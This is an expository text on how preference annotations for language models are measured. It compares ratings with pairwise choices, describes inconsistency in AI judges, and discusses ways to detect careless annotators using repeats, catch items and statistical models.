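Correction formulas are much harder to transfer from gambles to judgments of text. The formulas for gambles rely on decades of estimates of how people weight chances and losses, and even after correction, many gaps between methods remained. A project that found a consistent gap between two ways of judging text would have to estimate its own correction, and would still need other evidence to decide which method to correct.

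## Comparing ratings with choices in annotation data

Annotation projects usually ask annotators either to rate each response, often from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7, or to choose between two responses. Some developers turn ratings into preferences by treating the higher-rated response as the winner. This assumes procedure invariance, meaning that people would put the responses in the same order whether they rated them or chose between them. A 1971 experiment with gambles showed that this assumption can fail badly.

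### Preference reversal

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), Lichtenstein and Slovic had 173 students choose between pairs of bets with nearly equal average winnings. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. After about an hour of other work, the students stated the lowest price at which they would sell each bet.

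In 42.5% of cases, students chose the safe bet but asked a higher price for the long shot. They did the opposite in only 3.1%. Near-ties don't explain these reversals. Students rated the strength of their preference for the safe bet from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong). The average was 3.10 when their prices later contradicted that preference and 3.06 when their prices agreed with it.

Another 14 students played for real money. They made every choice and set every price three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before the final round. They still chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher in 32% of cases, and did the opposite in 5%. Lichtenstein and Slovic also interviewed a student who, all three times, chose a 35/36 chance of winning 400 points over an 11/36 chance of winning 1,600. He priced the bet he had chosen at 400 points each time, and the other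 at 500, 650 and 550. Repeating only the choice or only the pricing would not have revealed the conflict, because he ranked the bets the same way each time he answered the same question.

A reversal like this could come from a cycle in the person's preferences or from an inaccurate price. Suppose someone chooses the safe bet over the long shot but prices them at $4 and $7. An analyst can then offer a sure $5 as an alternative to each bet. If the prices are accurate, the person will take the long shot over $5 and $5 over the safe bet, which makes a cycle with the original choice. If they take $5 over the long shot, their choices may be transitive, and $7 was too high a price. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, concluded that intransitivity can't adequately explain the reversals. They attributed them mainly to the change of question, and in particular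 to people overpricing long shots. Their explanation is that people give payoffs more weight when they set a price than when they choose.

Lichtenstein and Slovic's earlier work suggested that people's ratings of a bet's attractiveness depend mostly on the probabilities, as their choices do, while the prices they set depend mostly on the amounts at stake. The classic preference reversal is between prices and choices, so it doesn't imply that annotators' ratings will contradict their choices.

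### Ratings and choices from different people

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, made the first systematic comparison of ratings and choices for language-model feedback. They hired 26 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge responses from Alpaca-7B, a small open model. Thirteen rated 1,000 responses on a scale of 1 to 7. The other thirteen saw the same responses in 500 pairs and either picked the better one or marked the pair "equal". Four workers judged each item, and the main analysis combined the answers of three. The researchers also had GPT-3.5 Turbo do both tasks on a much larger set, which gave about 42,000 comparisons.

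| Ratings compared with choices | People | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Same result | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Tie by one method only | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Ratings and choices disagreed on nearly 60% of pairs, both for people and for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Agreement was hardly better than chance. With this many ties, unrelated ratings and choices would match on 33% of pairs for people and 38% for the model, so kappa is only 0.11 for people and 0.06 for the model.

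Most of the disagreements involve a tie, though, and the model's ties are suspect. The prompt allowed GPT-3.5 Turbo to name only a winner. Bansal and colleagues ran each pair in both orders and recorded "equal" when the verdict changed. It changed on 47.1% of pairs, close to the 50% expected from random choices.

The human result has a different weakness. Separate groups rated and chose, so it combines the effects of changing the question and changing the person. Another figure from the same study suggests how much the person matters. Bansal and colleagues compared one worker's choices with the combined choices of three others, giving half credit if only one side said "equal", and found 62.7% agreement. Scored the same way, the ratings and choices in the table have 63.1% agreement (40.6% + 45.0%/2). Changing both the question and the people produced no more disagreement than changing the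 people alone.

This doesn't rule out an effect of the question. The 63.1% compares two combined answers, which should be less noisy than one worker's, and the lower noise could mask such an effect. But we can't tell from the study how often one person's ratings would contradict their own choices.

Bansal and colleagues also tried a third format, in which annotators saw the two responses together and rated each one. These ratings disagreed with the separate ratings on 58% of 500 pairs, about as often as choices did. Seeing the responses side by side may affect judgments more than whether annotators rate or choose. The separate ratings may also just be noisy, and repeating them would have shown whether they were.

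### Which model wins

Whether the question asked for ratings or choices also affected which model looked best. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5 Turbo's ratings and another on its choices. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 Alpaca responses to each of 553 new instructions, and people compared the picks with responses from an older OpenAI model, DaVinci-003.

When people judged by choosing, Alpaca alone won 33.9% of comparisons. It won 39.2% when the ratings-trained reward model picked its responses and 45.1% when the choice-trained one did. When people judged by rating, the ratings-trained model improved on Alpaca alone by 5.0 points and the choice-trained model by 4.3. A developer who evaluated with choices would clearly prefer the choice-trained reward model, while one who evaluated with ratings would see almost no difference. The ratings-trained model's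 0.7-point lead is too small to count as a reversal, since each win rate has a standard error of up to 2 points.

The winner did change when Bansal and colleagues used a different reward model and had GPT-3.5 Turbo judge the results. Its ratings favored the ratings-trained version by 47.7% to 42.0%, and its choices favored the choice-trained version by 47.3% to 43.9%. But it had also supplied the training data. Each reward model could have learned GPT-3.5 Turbo's quirks in answering one kind of question, then benefited when the evaluation used the same kind. The human evaluation, which doesn't have this problem, found a smaller effect.

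### Ratings and choices in one sitting

In HelpSteer2-Preference, the two methods agreed much better. Annotators rated the helpfulness of both responses on a five-point scale and then chose between them. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in helpfulness ratings and the strength of the preference.

When annotators rate two responses and then immediately choose between them, a match between the ratings and the choice is weak evidence that two separate measurements agree. An annotator who has just given one response a 4 and the other a 2 knows which one they are expected to choose. Any error in the ratings, such as overlooking a false claim, will probably carry over to the choice a minute later.

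The correlation also describes averages, which hide individual contradictions. The project kept the three most similar preferences for each pair, averaged them and rounded the result. It dropped the 10% of tasks on which even those three were far apart. Averaging alone can raise a correlation. If the random variation in one annotator's answers is as large as the real differences between pairs, and errors in ratings and choices are independent, one annotator's ratings and choices would correlate at 0.5, and the averages of three annotators at 0.75.

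When two responses had the same helpfulness score, the combined answers still favored one of them in 45.5% of cases. Wang and colleagues take this as support for their view that choices can separate responses that a five-point scale can't.

Guessing could produce a similar figure, because annotators had no tie option. If three annotators each toss a coin to decide which side is "slightly better", they all agree 25% of the time, and any split rounds to zero. With four annotators, keeping the three most similar answers makes a 3–1 split look unanimous, and the rate rises to 62.5%. With five, at least three always agree, so every pair ends up with a preference. Each task had three to five annotators, so 45.5% is within the range that guessing could produce.

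A reward model trained only on the helpfulness ratings scored 93.0 on RewardBench. Training it further on the choices, weighted by preference strength, raised the score to 93.7. The choices may therefore contain some information that the ratings lack, but the 0.7-point gain is small.

### AI judges' scores and verdicts

An AI judge can score and compare the same responses in separate runs, without seeing its earlier answers. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) had judges score responses from 1 to 5 and compare each pair in both orders. They counted a tie if the two verdicts differed. Scores conflicted with verdicts on 23.3% of pairs for Llama 3.1 70B, 28.0% for GPT-4o and 36.7% for Llama 3.2 3B. These rates count any mismatch, including equal scores with a winner and unequal scores with a tie, so they don't show how often a judge picked the response it had scored lower.

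Rounding causes some of these conflicts. Suppose a judge gives one response a 60% probability of a 4 and a 40% probability of a 5, and another a 60% probability of a 4 and a 40% probability of a 3. The most probable score is 4 for both, but the averages are 4.4 and 3.6. Using averages like these reduced Llama 3.1 70B's conflict rate from 23.3% to 17.1%. With a 100-point scale as well, the rate was 17.9%. GPT-4o improved less, from 28.0% to 24.0% with both changes. Its remaining conflicts could be reversals or tied verdicts, which nearly always count as conflicts once the scores are fine enough to differ.

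Newer models have the same problem on close pairs. In SAGE, the test of 13 AI judges described earlier, Feng and colleagues also had each judge score every response twice, then checked whether the response with the higher average score won the direct comparison. For GPT-5 Chat, it did on 77.7% of pairs in the easy set and 41.5% in the hard set, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 68.5% and 32.5%.

All 13 judges had below 50% agreement between their scores and verdicts on the hard set. Random verdicts would match the scores half the time if the scores never tied, so ties probably account for many of the failures. Llama 3.1 8B changed its verdict most often after an order swap, yet it ranked third in agreement on the hard set, while Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its verdict least often and ranked eighth. A judge might do well on this measure because it spreads its scores more widely.

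### Contradictions that come from ties

Ties also caused most of the transitivity failures in *TrustJudge*. In a typical case, a judge tied A with B and B with C but preferred A to C. Llama 3.1 70B violated transitivity at least once in 15.2% of sets of five responses, and GPT-4o did so in 24.3%. Wang, Song and colleagues reduced these rates to 4.4% and 6.0% by adding the judge's probabilities from both orders of the responses and taking the most probable outcome, which left fewer ties.

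But ties like these can be reasonable, as the section on counting cycles explained, and *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) makes the same argument for AI judges. Its experiments used texts that people had already rated or compared, such as essays with scores from 1 to 6. Across judges, the rate of non-transitive results correlated at 0.93 with the rate of inconsistent verdicts, so the non-transitive rate added little information. Gemma 3 4B had far more non-transitive results than GPT-5.4-nano, but its ranking was not significantly worse at matching the human ratings.

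Reducing ties can therefore make verdicts more consistent without making them more accurate. Accuracy did rise in *TrustJudge*, from 80.4% to 81.6% for Llama 3.1 70B and from 72.1% to 78.9% for Llama 3.2 3B. However, a tie counted as an error when one response was better according to the human-checked answers, which favors any method that declares fewer ties.

### Coarse scales and true reversals

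When a rating scale is coarse, an annotator's ratings and choices can differ without contradicting each other. An annotator who would score two summaries 3.4 and 2.6 if the form accepted decimals will give both a 3 on a five-point scale, then choose the first. Scores can also cluster near the top of the scale. In Yagubyan's study, the judges gave nearly all the responses high scores, with averages of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, which left little room to show that one was better.

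An example from Bansal and colleagues looks much more like a true reversal. The task was to write a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words that used the word "peeling" and named two people once each. Neither response included a blank. Response 1 asked which of two people was better at peeling oranges. Response 2 told a story of about 60 words and gave away the answer. When three annotators compared the responses, two preferred Response 2, and one of these two called Response 1 "kind of boring in comparison". Three other annotators rated Response 1 at 4, 4 and 5. In another set of ratings, Response 2 received only 2, 1 and 2, mainly for breaking the rules.

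A finer scale would not remove this conflict. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people focus on different qualities when they rate and when they choose. Their abstract describes raters as favoring denser responses and choosers as favoring accuracy, but in this example the choosers preferred the denser response and the raters penalized it, so it is unclear which method favors which quality. The raters and choosers were also different people, so they might simply have disagreed with each other.

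Even when one person gives both answers, a single reversal may be a slip. Suppose someone's choices give their usual answer 90% of the time, and their ratings put the responses in their usual order 80% of the time. If both questions measure the same preference and the slips are independent, the two methods agree on

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of pairs.

Self-agreement would be 82% for the choices and 68% for the order of the ratings. A project that found 60% agreement between the methods would have evidence that the type of question affected the answers, but a project that found 74% would not. To make this comparison, a project has to repeat both questions with the same annotators, which neither Bansal and colleagues nor HelpSteer2-Preference did.

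### Agreement and shared bias

Triangulation works best when the two methods are unlikely to make the same errors. Suppose ratings and choices each identify the better response 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of pairs, and the response they agree on is the better one 94% of the time (0.64/0.68). If they always make the same errors, they agree on every pair, but this higher agreement is less informative because the response they agree on is still the better one only 80% of the time.

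Ratings and choices could agree because annotators favor longer responses in both, and researchers can check for this directly. In Bansal and colleagues' data, preferred and rejected responses both averaged 49.5 words, so a general preference for length doesn't explain the agreement. The same check can't detect a preference for confident tone or flattery, which are harder to measure.

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) deliberately added such features to responses from MT-Bench. They took the response that an AI judge had preferred less, made it more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and had the judge evaluate the pair again. The preference changed on about 35% of pairs when the judge chose between the responses and about 9% when it scored each separately. For wordier versions, the figures were 35.2% and 9.3%. Wordiness changed some results even with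 separate scoring, so agreement between the two methods doesn't confirm that a wordy response is better. These figures may be somewhat too high, because the rewriting could have improved some responses and the judge might have changed a few verdicts anyway.

### Deciding which method is right

If ratings and choices are meant to measure the same thing but disagree, at least one must be wrong, though the disagreement alone doesn't show which. In the "peeling" example, the task sets a word limit and other explicit rules, so the low ratings for Response 2 are easier to defend than the choices in its favor.

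Tripathi and colleagues created an outside standard of this kind for a whole dataset. Both responses in each pair followed three formatting instructions, which a program could check, but one was more assertive, wordier or more flattering. They told four AI judges to assess only the formatting, so the correct result was a tie. The judges gave both responses the same score on 85% to 93% of pairs, but called a tie on only 2% to 7% when asked to choose between them. Scores were clearly more accurate here, but a judge that gave every response a 7 would have been perfect on these pairs, so the result doesn't show that scores are better at finding real differences.

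No program can check which response a person would rather receive. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) found large inconsistencies when language models answered questions about single items and pairs of offers on behalf of people who had described their preferences. It proposes asking those people the same questions to find out which form of question, if either, recovers their stated values. This would also show whether the models are less consistent than the people they stand in for.

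## Careless annotators and near-ties

Suppose two annotators, Ana and Ben, each repeat their own earlier answer on 72% of the pairs they see twice. Ana reads everything carefully, but half of her pairs are near-ties. She picks her usual answer 97% of the time on clear pairs and 55% of the time on near-ties. Ben sees only clear pairs, but he answers 29% of them at random without reading.

Ana's self-agreement is 0.97² + 0.03² = 94.2% on clear pairs and 0.55² + 0.45² = 50.5% on near-ties, for an average of 72.3%. Ben picks the better response with probability 0.71 × 0.97 + 0.29 × 0.5 = 83.4%, so his self-agreement is 0.834² + 0.166² = 72.3%, the same as Ana's. More repeats would only make the estimate of this figure more precise.

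The monitoring model of Liu and colleagues uses one disagreement rate, d, for all items, so it would give Ana and Ben the same effort estimate. With d at 0.1, that estimate is (0.723 − 0.5)/0.45, or about 50%. Ben read the pair both times on roughly that share of repeats (0.71²), but Ana read every pair and would still lose her bonus.

Self-agreement near 70% is common among attentive people who face close choices. In *Experience and rationality under risk*, researchers narrowed down the point at which each participant found two options equally good, then presented one of the last choices again. Participants chose the same option in 70.8% of cases, which the researchers considered satisfactory.

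### Self-agreement by closeness

If Ben also judged near-ties, he and Ana would differ only on the clear pairs:

| Self-agreement | Clear pairs | Near-ties |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 94% | 50.5% |
| Ben | 72% | 50.3% |

Repeating near-ties is therefore useless for detecting carelessness, but repeating clear pairs works well. With 30 repeated clear pairs and a pass mark of 26 matches, a project would wrongly fail someone like Ana about 3% of the time and wrongly pass someone like Ben about 5% of the time.

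It is hard to know which pairs are clear. A project could use pairs on which other annotators agree, but some of those may be near-ties for Ana, and she may find it easy to judge pairs that the others disagree on.

### Repeated choices between kidney patients

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, compared how the same people judged easy and hard pairs. Participants from Prolific decided which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. They judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the pairs appeared in every session. In the second study, these six appeared twice per session, so a participant could judge each one 20 times. The patients switched sides at random and their details appeared in a varying order, which made the repeats harder to recognise.

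Three of the six pairs had an obvious answer, and the researchers designed the other three to divide people. In one of these, Patient A would gain 10 years of life, had one elderly dependent, had waited 5 years, could work 20 hours a week afterwards and was underweight. Patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependents, had waited 3 years, could work 40 hours and was obese. Participants chose Patient A 53% of the time.

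| Study and type of pair | Choices of the more popular patient | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| First study (19 people), uncontroversial | 99%, 99.5%, 99% | 99%, 99.5%, 99% |
| First study, meant to be controversial | 92%, 92%, 59% | 95%, 94%, 90% |
| Second study (52 people), uncontroversial | 99%, 99.7%, 99.5% | 99%, 99.6%, 99.4% |
| Second study, controversial | 63%, 53%, 72% | 86%, 86%, 88% |

Stability here is the share of times a participant chose the patient they chose more often. It can't fall below 50%, and someone who answered at random 20 times would average 59%. A stability of 86% to 88% corresponds to self-agreement of roughly 80%.

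Participants split 53 to 47 on the pair, but their average stability was 86%, so most had a clear favourite and they disagreed about which it was. A project that treats disagreement between annotators as a sign of a near-tie would be wrong about many of these people.

Boerstler and colleagues therefore measured closeness separately for each person. They used each participant's choices to estimate how much weight that person gave to each detail, then added up the weights to get a priority score for each patient. On the controversial pairs, participants were more stable when their own scores for the two patients were further apart (a correlation of 0.43), though this leaves most of the variation unexplained. The method itself also produces part of the correlation, because the repeated answers were among the choices used to estimate the weights, so repeated switching by a participant would have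 brought their two scores closer together.

Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes. On each controversial pair, answers that went against a participant's usual choice took a median of 8 seconds, compared with 6 seconds for the others. Average stability was 93.1% across all repeated pairs and 92.1% when the researchers counted only answers that took at least nine seconds. Misclicks were probably rare. In the second study, participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time.

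However, the researchers had already screened out much of the carelessness. They discarded every session in which a participant failed an attention check, such as by giving the kidney to a patient who would lose years of life from the transplant. They also excluded people who gave fewer than 300 answers, which left 52 of the 82 recruits in the second study. The results therefore show how much attentive people change their answers, but not how common inattention is among unscreened participants.

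In a further test, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each participant's choices in each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs. In the second study, predictions from models of the same participant matched on 80% of pairs on average, and those from models of different participants matched on 73%. Same-participant agreement was 89% for simulated participants who followed a fixed rule perfectly. The researchers took the gap between 80% and 89% as evidence that people change how they decide from session to session. Random errors could also explain the gap, because the simulated participants made none. A person with fixed priorities who guessed on close pairs would give each session's model slightly different data.

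### Catch items

Catch items have obvious answers, so a project doesn't have to estimate how close the options are. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) describes a study that included three catch items in every batch of 30 posts. Each item specified which label to select, and the researchers dropped any batch in which a participant failed two of the three.

A rule like this rarely catches someone who is careless only some of the time. If each catch item had two possible answers, Ben would fail any given one 14.5% of the time, which is half his rate of random answers. He would fail at least two out of three only 6% of the time. Someone who never read the items would still pass half the time.

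Group averages can hide even more. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a large preference-collection project that organised annotators into groups of 500. A group could start the main task once its members had passed at least 85% of their attention tests in training. If those tests had two possible answers, a group made up entirely of people like Ben would be expected to pass. The project also checked individuals and removed more than 350 who failed several checks.

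Perception researchers call Ben's random answers lapses. *Psychophysical measurements in children* explains that nobody can identify a lapse from a single wrong answer, but lapses limit accuracy even on the easiest items. With a lapse rate of 5%, accuracy levels off at 97.5%, because half of the random answers are right by chance.

Estimating this limit takes many items. In *Psychophysics with children*, participants had 16 catch trials, so one error implied a lapse rate of 12.5% and two errors a rate of 25%. After one error, the 95% confidence interval for the lapse rate runs from almost zero to about 60%.

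Attentive annotators can still fail a catch item. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* notes that errors on the easiest items can come from low sensitivity, since even those items may be hard for some participants. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) reports that only 24% of crowd workers passed a check that the researchers had designed to be simple and visible, despite screening and a bonus for passing. The rest may have been skimming, but the texts were long and the check may have been harder than it looked.

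Two language models, Gemma 3 and o3-mini, passed the same check, so a worker who pasted the task into a chatbot might have passed too. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* prohibited AI use, blocked known AI browser agents and flagged participants who selected and copied the text.

*Learning to Pay Attention* (2026) tested ways to detect inattentive survey respondents on nine datasets. It found that items that give a strict instruction identify inattention much more clearly than comprehension questions or self-reports. But an annotator can learn to spot such instructions and skim everything else.

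### Dominated pairs

A dominated pair is harder to recognise as a test. In such a pair, one option is worse in at least one respect and better in none, so a careful person should reject it whatever their priorities. In *Is the value of a life or life-year saved context specific?*, 8 of 274 respondents to a health survey chose the dominated option. One chose the more expensive programme and gave the reason "costs less". The researchers concluded that these respondents were careless rather than irrational.

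If guessing caused all 8 errors in 274, about 6% of respondents would have been guessing, since a random answer is right half the time. But some of the errors may have had other causes. In *Preferences for working in rural clinics among trainee health professionals in Uganda*, between 3% and 8% of students in each of four health professions chose a dominated job, and the researchers kept their data because such choices may follow legitimate decision rules.

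An annotation project could create a dominated response by copying a good one and adding a false statement. Even a careful annotator would miss the error if they didn't know the statement was false, so the project should use errors that annotators can recognize without special knowledge, such as a sentence that contradicts the one before it.

### Stated strength and response time

Annotators can also report how close a pair is. In the memory study, participants repeated strong preferences more often than slight ones. Ana's mismatches should therefore mostly involve slight preferences, while Ben's should also include strong ones. But this test is easy to defeat, because an annotator who clicks "slightly better" on everything will look like a careful annotator with difficult pairs.

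Response time is harder to fake, because a careless annotator would have to wait before answering to look careful. In the drift-diffusion model, a person collects noisy evidence until it is strong enough to favour one option, which happens sooner when the options differ more. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) notes that cognitive experiments have found faster decisions for stronger preferences. Under the model, if a person requires the same amount of evidence each time, a pair on which they pick one side 97% of the time takes them on average about 54% as long as a pair on which they pick one side 55% of the time. A changed answer after a long decision therefore suggests a near-tie, as in the kidney study, while a changed answer after two seconds suggests carelessness.

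Measuring decision time works best when the items are short. If reading two chatbot responses takes 40 seconds and deciding between them takes two to four seconds, differences in length and reading speed will obscure the difference in decision time. An annotator who leaves the screen will also appear to have taken a long time to decide.

In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) tested these signals on MultiPref, a dataset in which each pair has four annotations from a pool of 227 crowd workers. They trained reward models to give larger score differences to pairs where a signal indicated a stronger preference. Using agreement among the four annotators as the signal raised the RewardBench 2 score by 3.0 percentage points over ordinary Bradley-Terry training. Using stated strength raised it by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant, and using response time did not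 help. The annotators also had to rate categories and write justifications, which may have obscured how long they spent on the choice itself.

This tested what improves a reward model, so it doesn't show that agreement is the best measure of how close a pair is for one annotator. Unanimous labels may also be more accurate, which would help training for a different reason.

### Estimating carelessness and closeness together

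A project that doesn't know which pairs are clear can try to estimate this from the same answers it uses to judge the annotators. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, add a number q to the Bradley-Terry model for each annotator. It is the probability that an answer is a real judgment and not a coin toss:

P(A over B) = q / (1 + e^(−(a − b))) + (1 − q)/2.

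Ben's q is 0.71. To estimate q and the scores, a computer starts with rough values and calculates how likely each answer is to be a real judgment. It then updates every q and every score, giving more weight to the answers that are probably real, and repeats the process until the numbers settle. For an annotator whose current q is 0.71, the calculation gives:

| Answer | Chance that it was a real judgment |
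|---|---|
| Better response in a clear pair (97%) | 83% |
| Worse response in a clear pair | 13% |
| Slightly better response in a near-tie (55%) | 73% |
| Slightly worse response in a near-tie | 69% |

An error on a clear pair is strong evidence that the annotator is guessing, but either answer on a near-tie barely changes the estimate of q. Ana's q would therefore stay high even though she changes about half of her answers on near-ties.

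The scores have to come largely from other people's answers, so annotators must judge some of the same items. Aczel and colleagues found that their model needs several annotators and several comparisons from each. With few of either, it did about as well as a simpler model that ignores annotator quality. It helped most with unscreened raters. When the researchers repeatedly resampled these raters' comparisons of 28 image-compression models, their model identified the official winner in 61% of samples, compared with 24% for the simpler one. With screened raters, both identified the winner in about 99% of samples or more. Aczel and Theis worked for a company that sells this kind of evaluation and that paid for these data.

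Most preference datasets have much less overlap between comparisons. The 28 image-compression models were compared many times, but a particular pair of chatbot responses usually appears only once in a dataset. Researchers then have to estimate how close the two responses are from the judgments of the few people who compared them, or with a reward model that generalises from similar pairs.

*Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) tested a related approach on six labeling datasets. The simplest model gives each annotator an ability and each item a difficulty, and the chance of a correct label depends on the difference between the two. On most datasets, the estimates correlated strongly with those from models given the correct answers. Recovery appeared to get harder as the number of traits increased.

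Such models may fit the data equally well if every label is reversed and the annotators are assumed to be reliably wrong. Wullschleger and colleagues avoid this by starting from the majority vote, and *Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty* (2024) proposes a constraint that excludes annotators who work against the truth.

### Poor judgment or poor attention

Random answers are only one way to model an unreliable annotator. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, instead multiply the score difference by the annotator's precision, g:

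P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g(a − b))).

An annotator with low precision has trouble seeing small differences but still notices large ones. On a clear pair with a score difference of 3.5, an annotator with a precision of 0.46 picks the better response 83% of the time, the same as Ben with his coin tosses. When the difference is 7, that annotator picks the better response 96% of the time and Ben only 85%. A project therefore needs some extremely clear pairs to tell an unskilled annotator from an inattentive one.

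Precision also has no fixed scale, because doubling every score difference and halving every precision leaves the probabilities unchanged. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, suggest fixing the average precision at 1. Annotators can then be compared only with each other. If they all became half as precise, the average would stay at 1 and the estimated score differences between responses would shrink.

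Random answers can create the same confusion. If everyone answered like Ben and all pairs were equally clear, attentive annotators judging pairs with a score difference of 1.6 would explain the 83% just as well. Catch items resolve the ambiguity because the project team already knows they are clear.

These models also assume that everyone shares one ranking. Xie and colleagues say their method is for judgments that differ because of expertise, such as couriers' assessments of how difficult a delivery route is, not for individual tastes. In a preference project, an annotator who likes blunt answers when most people prefer gentle ones would get a low quality estimate. Among Aczel and colleagues' unscreened raters, the correlation between estimated quality and agreement with the final ranking was 0.72. Repeating the pairs would distinguish unusual tastes from guessing.

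### Inconsistency on pairs that hardly matter

AI judges don't get bored or skip the reading, but they are still inconsistent. *Pair Difficulty Matters* argues that most of this inconsistency comes from close pairs, which have little effect on a ranking. If A scores 0.2 above B, the Bradley-Terry model gives A a 55% chance of being preferred, so a reversal is unsurprising. If A scores 3.5 higher, that chance is 97%, and a verdict for B is strong evidence of an error.

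The researchers first simulated judges that agreed with a simulated person on exactly 60% of pairs. The judges differed only in whether their disagreements fell on close or distant pairs. Judges with more disagreements on distant pairs produced rankings that matched the true one less well.

They then ran six real judges on 200 school texts that teachers had compared for readability and 200 graded student essays, showing each pair in both orders. The table shows four of the judges on the school texts. The "closest" and "furthest" pairs are the quarters with the smallest and largest differences in the teachers' ranking.

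| Judge | Same verdict after swap, closest | Same verdict after swap, furthest | Same verdict after swap, all pairs | Correlation with teachers' ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 57% | 96% | 76% | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66% | 96% | 80% | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 72% | 90% | 78% | 0.69 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 9% | 46% | 22% | 0.68 |

GPT-5.4-nano was the most consistent of these four on close pairs, but its ranking was much less accurate than GPT-5.4-mini's. Across all judges and both sets of texts, ranking accuracy correlated at 0.90 with consistency on distant pairs, 0.56 with overall consistency and 0.25 with consistency on close pairs. Only the first correlation was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but with just 12 data points, the 0.56 correlation is too uncertain to dismiss.

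The argument is strongest for ranking texts of widely varying quality. *Pair Difficulty Matters* acknowledges that close pairs matter more on a leaderboard of similar models. They may also matter more in training, where developers often compare several responses from the same language model. A judge that always picked the longer response in near-ties could still rank texts well, but a model trained on its choices would learn to write longer responses.

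### Annotators who give up on hard pairs

Suppose a third annotator, Cleo, reads closely when one response looks bad but picks at random when both look decent. She passes the catch items, repeats her answers on clear pairs and marks "slightly better" on the rest. Her answers look just like Ana's. On near-ties, Ana agrees with herself 50.5% of the time and Cleo 50%. Telling the two apart with 5% error rates would take more than 100,000 repeats.

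The difference is that Cleo might have had a firm preference on some of those pairs if she had read them properly. Clear agreement among other annotators would be a reason to suspect she was careless, but it wouldn't prove it, since the two responses could still be equally good by her own standards. Slow answers wouldn't show that she read carefully either, because she may have been distracted.

To learn more, a project could offer a bonus for careful reading on a random half of the hard pairs, or impose a minimum reading time, and repeat all the hard pairs later. If self-agreement rises from 50% to 65% on the half with the bonus, lack of effort caused some of the earlier changes in annotators' answers. Boerstler and colleagues likewise call for experiments that manipulate the possible causes, since their own evidence is correlational.

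If self-agreement stays at 50%, the cause is still uncertain. The bonus may have been too small, or Cleo may not know enough about the subject to tell the responses apart. She may have weighed both responses and found them equally good. Or she may never have decided what she wants from a response, in which case reading more carefully won't make her answers more stable.

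## Unsettled and changing preferences

People can fill in a form without having decided what they want. Interviewers asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some questions, people changed sides so often that Converse (1964), in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, concluded that many had no opinion and were picking an answer to please the interviewer. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

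### Answers without an opinion

In Converse's simplest model, some people have a fixed opinion and the rest answer at random. Random answers to a two-sided question change half the time, so if 30% of people change sides between the first two interviews, 60% have no opinion. The other half of that 60% give the same answer twice by chance, so they would make up 30 of every 70 people who look consistent after a single repeat, or 43%.

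A third interview helps explain why the 30% changed sides. The table shows how many people would repeat their second answer under each of three explanations.

| Explanation | Those who had changed sides | Those who had not |
|---|---|---|
| 60% answer at random, 40% have a fixed opinion | 50% | 79% |
| Everyone has a usual answer and gives it 82% of the time | 50% | 79% |
| 30% changed their minds once, for good | 100% | 100% |

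Lasting change is easy to recognise, but the first two rows are identical. If each person's answers are independent, the chance that three match depends only on how often two differ, so three interviews can't distinguish people with no opinion from people who waver around one. A fourth interview could, because answers would split two against two for 22.5% of people in the first case and 13.5% in the second.

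Answers to one of Converse's questions, about the government's role in housing and electric power, fitted his model well, but wavering opinions might have produced a similar pattern. In 1974, *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* used the same interviews to reject the claim that only 20% to 30% of Americans had real attitudes on policy, partly because real attitudes can vary over time.

### Preferences constructed while answering

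Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, argued that people often form a preference while answering a question, from whatever the question brings to mind. He used an old joke in which one baseball umpire calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and a third says they aren't anything until he calls them. Slovic thought the evidence on preferences fitted the third umpire best.

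In one experiment Slovic describes, people chose $1,600 in a year and a half over $2,500 in five years 74% of the time. But when they named the smallest immediate payment they would accept in place of each, they priced the $2,500 higher 75% of the time. As with gambles, Slovic's explanation is that amounts count for more when people set a price. In another experiment, people adjusted pairs of options until both seemed equally good, then chose between them in a later session. They tended to pick the option that was better on the more important attribute, whereas their choices should have been close to random if these had been ordinary near-ties.

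A constructed preference can therefore pass a plain repeat. The same question brings the same considerations to mind, and the person reaches the same answer. A reworded question is more likely to change it. With invented figures, the share of matching answers might look like this:

| Annotator | Same wording again | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Has a settled preference | 95% | 95% |
| Constructs a preference from the question | 90% | 60% |
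| Has no opinion | 50% | 50% |

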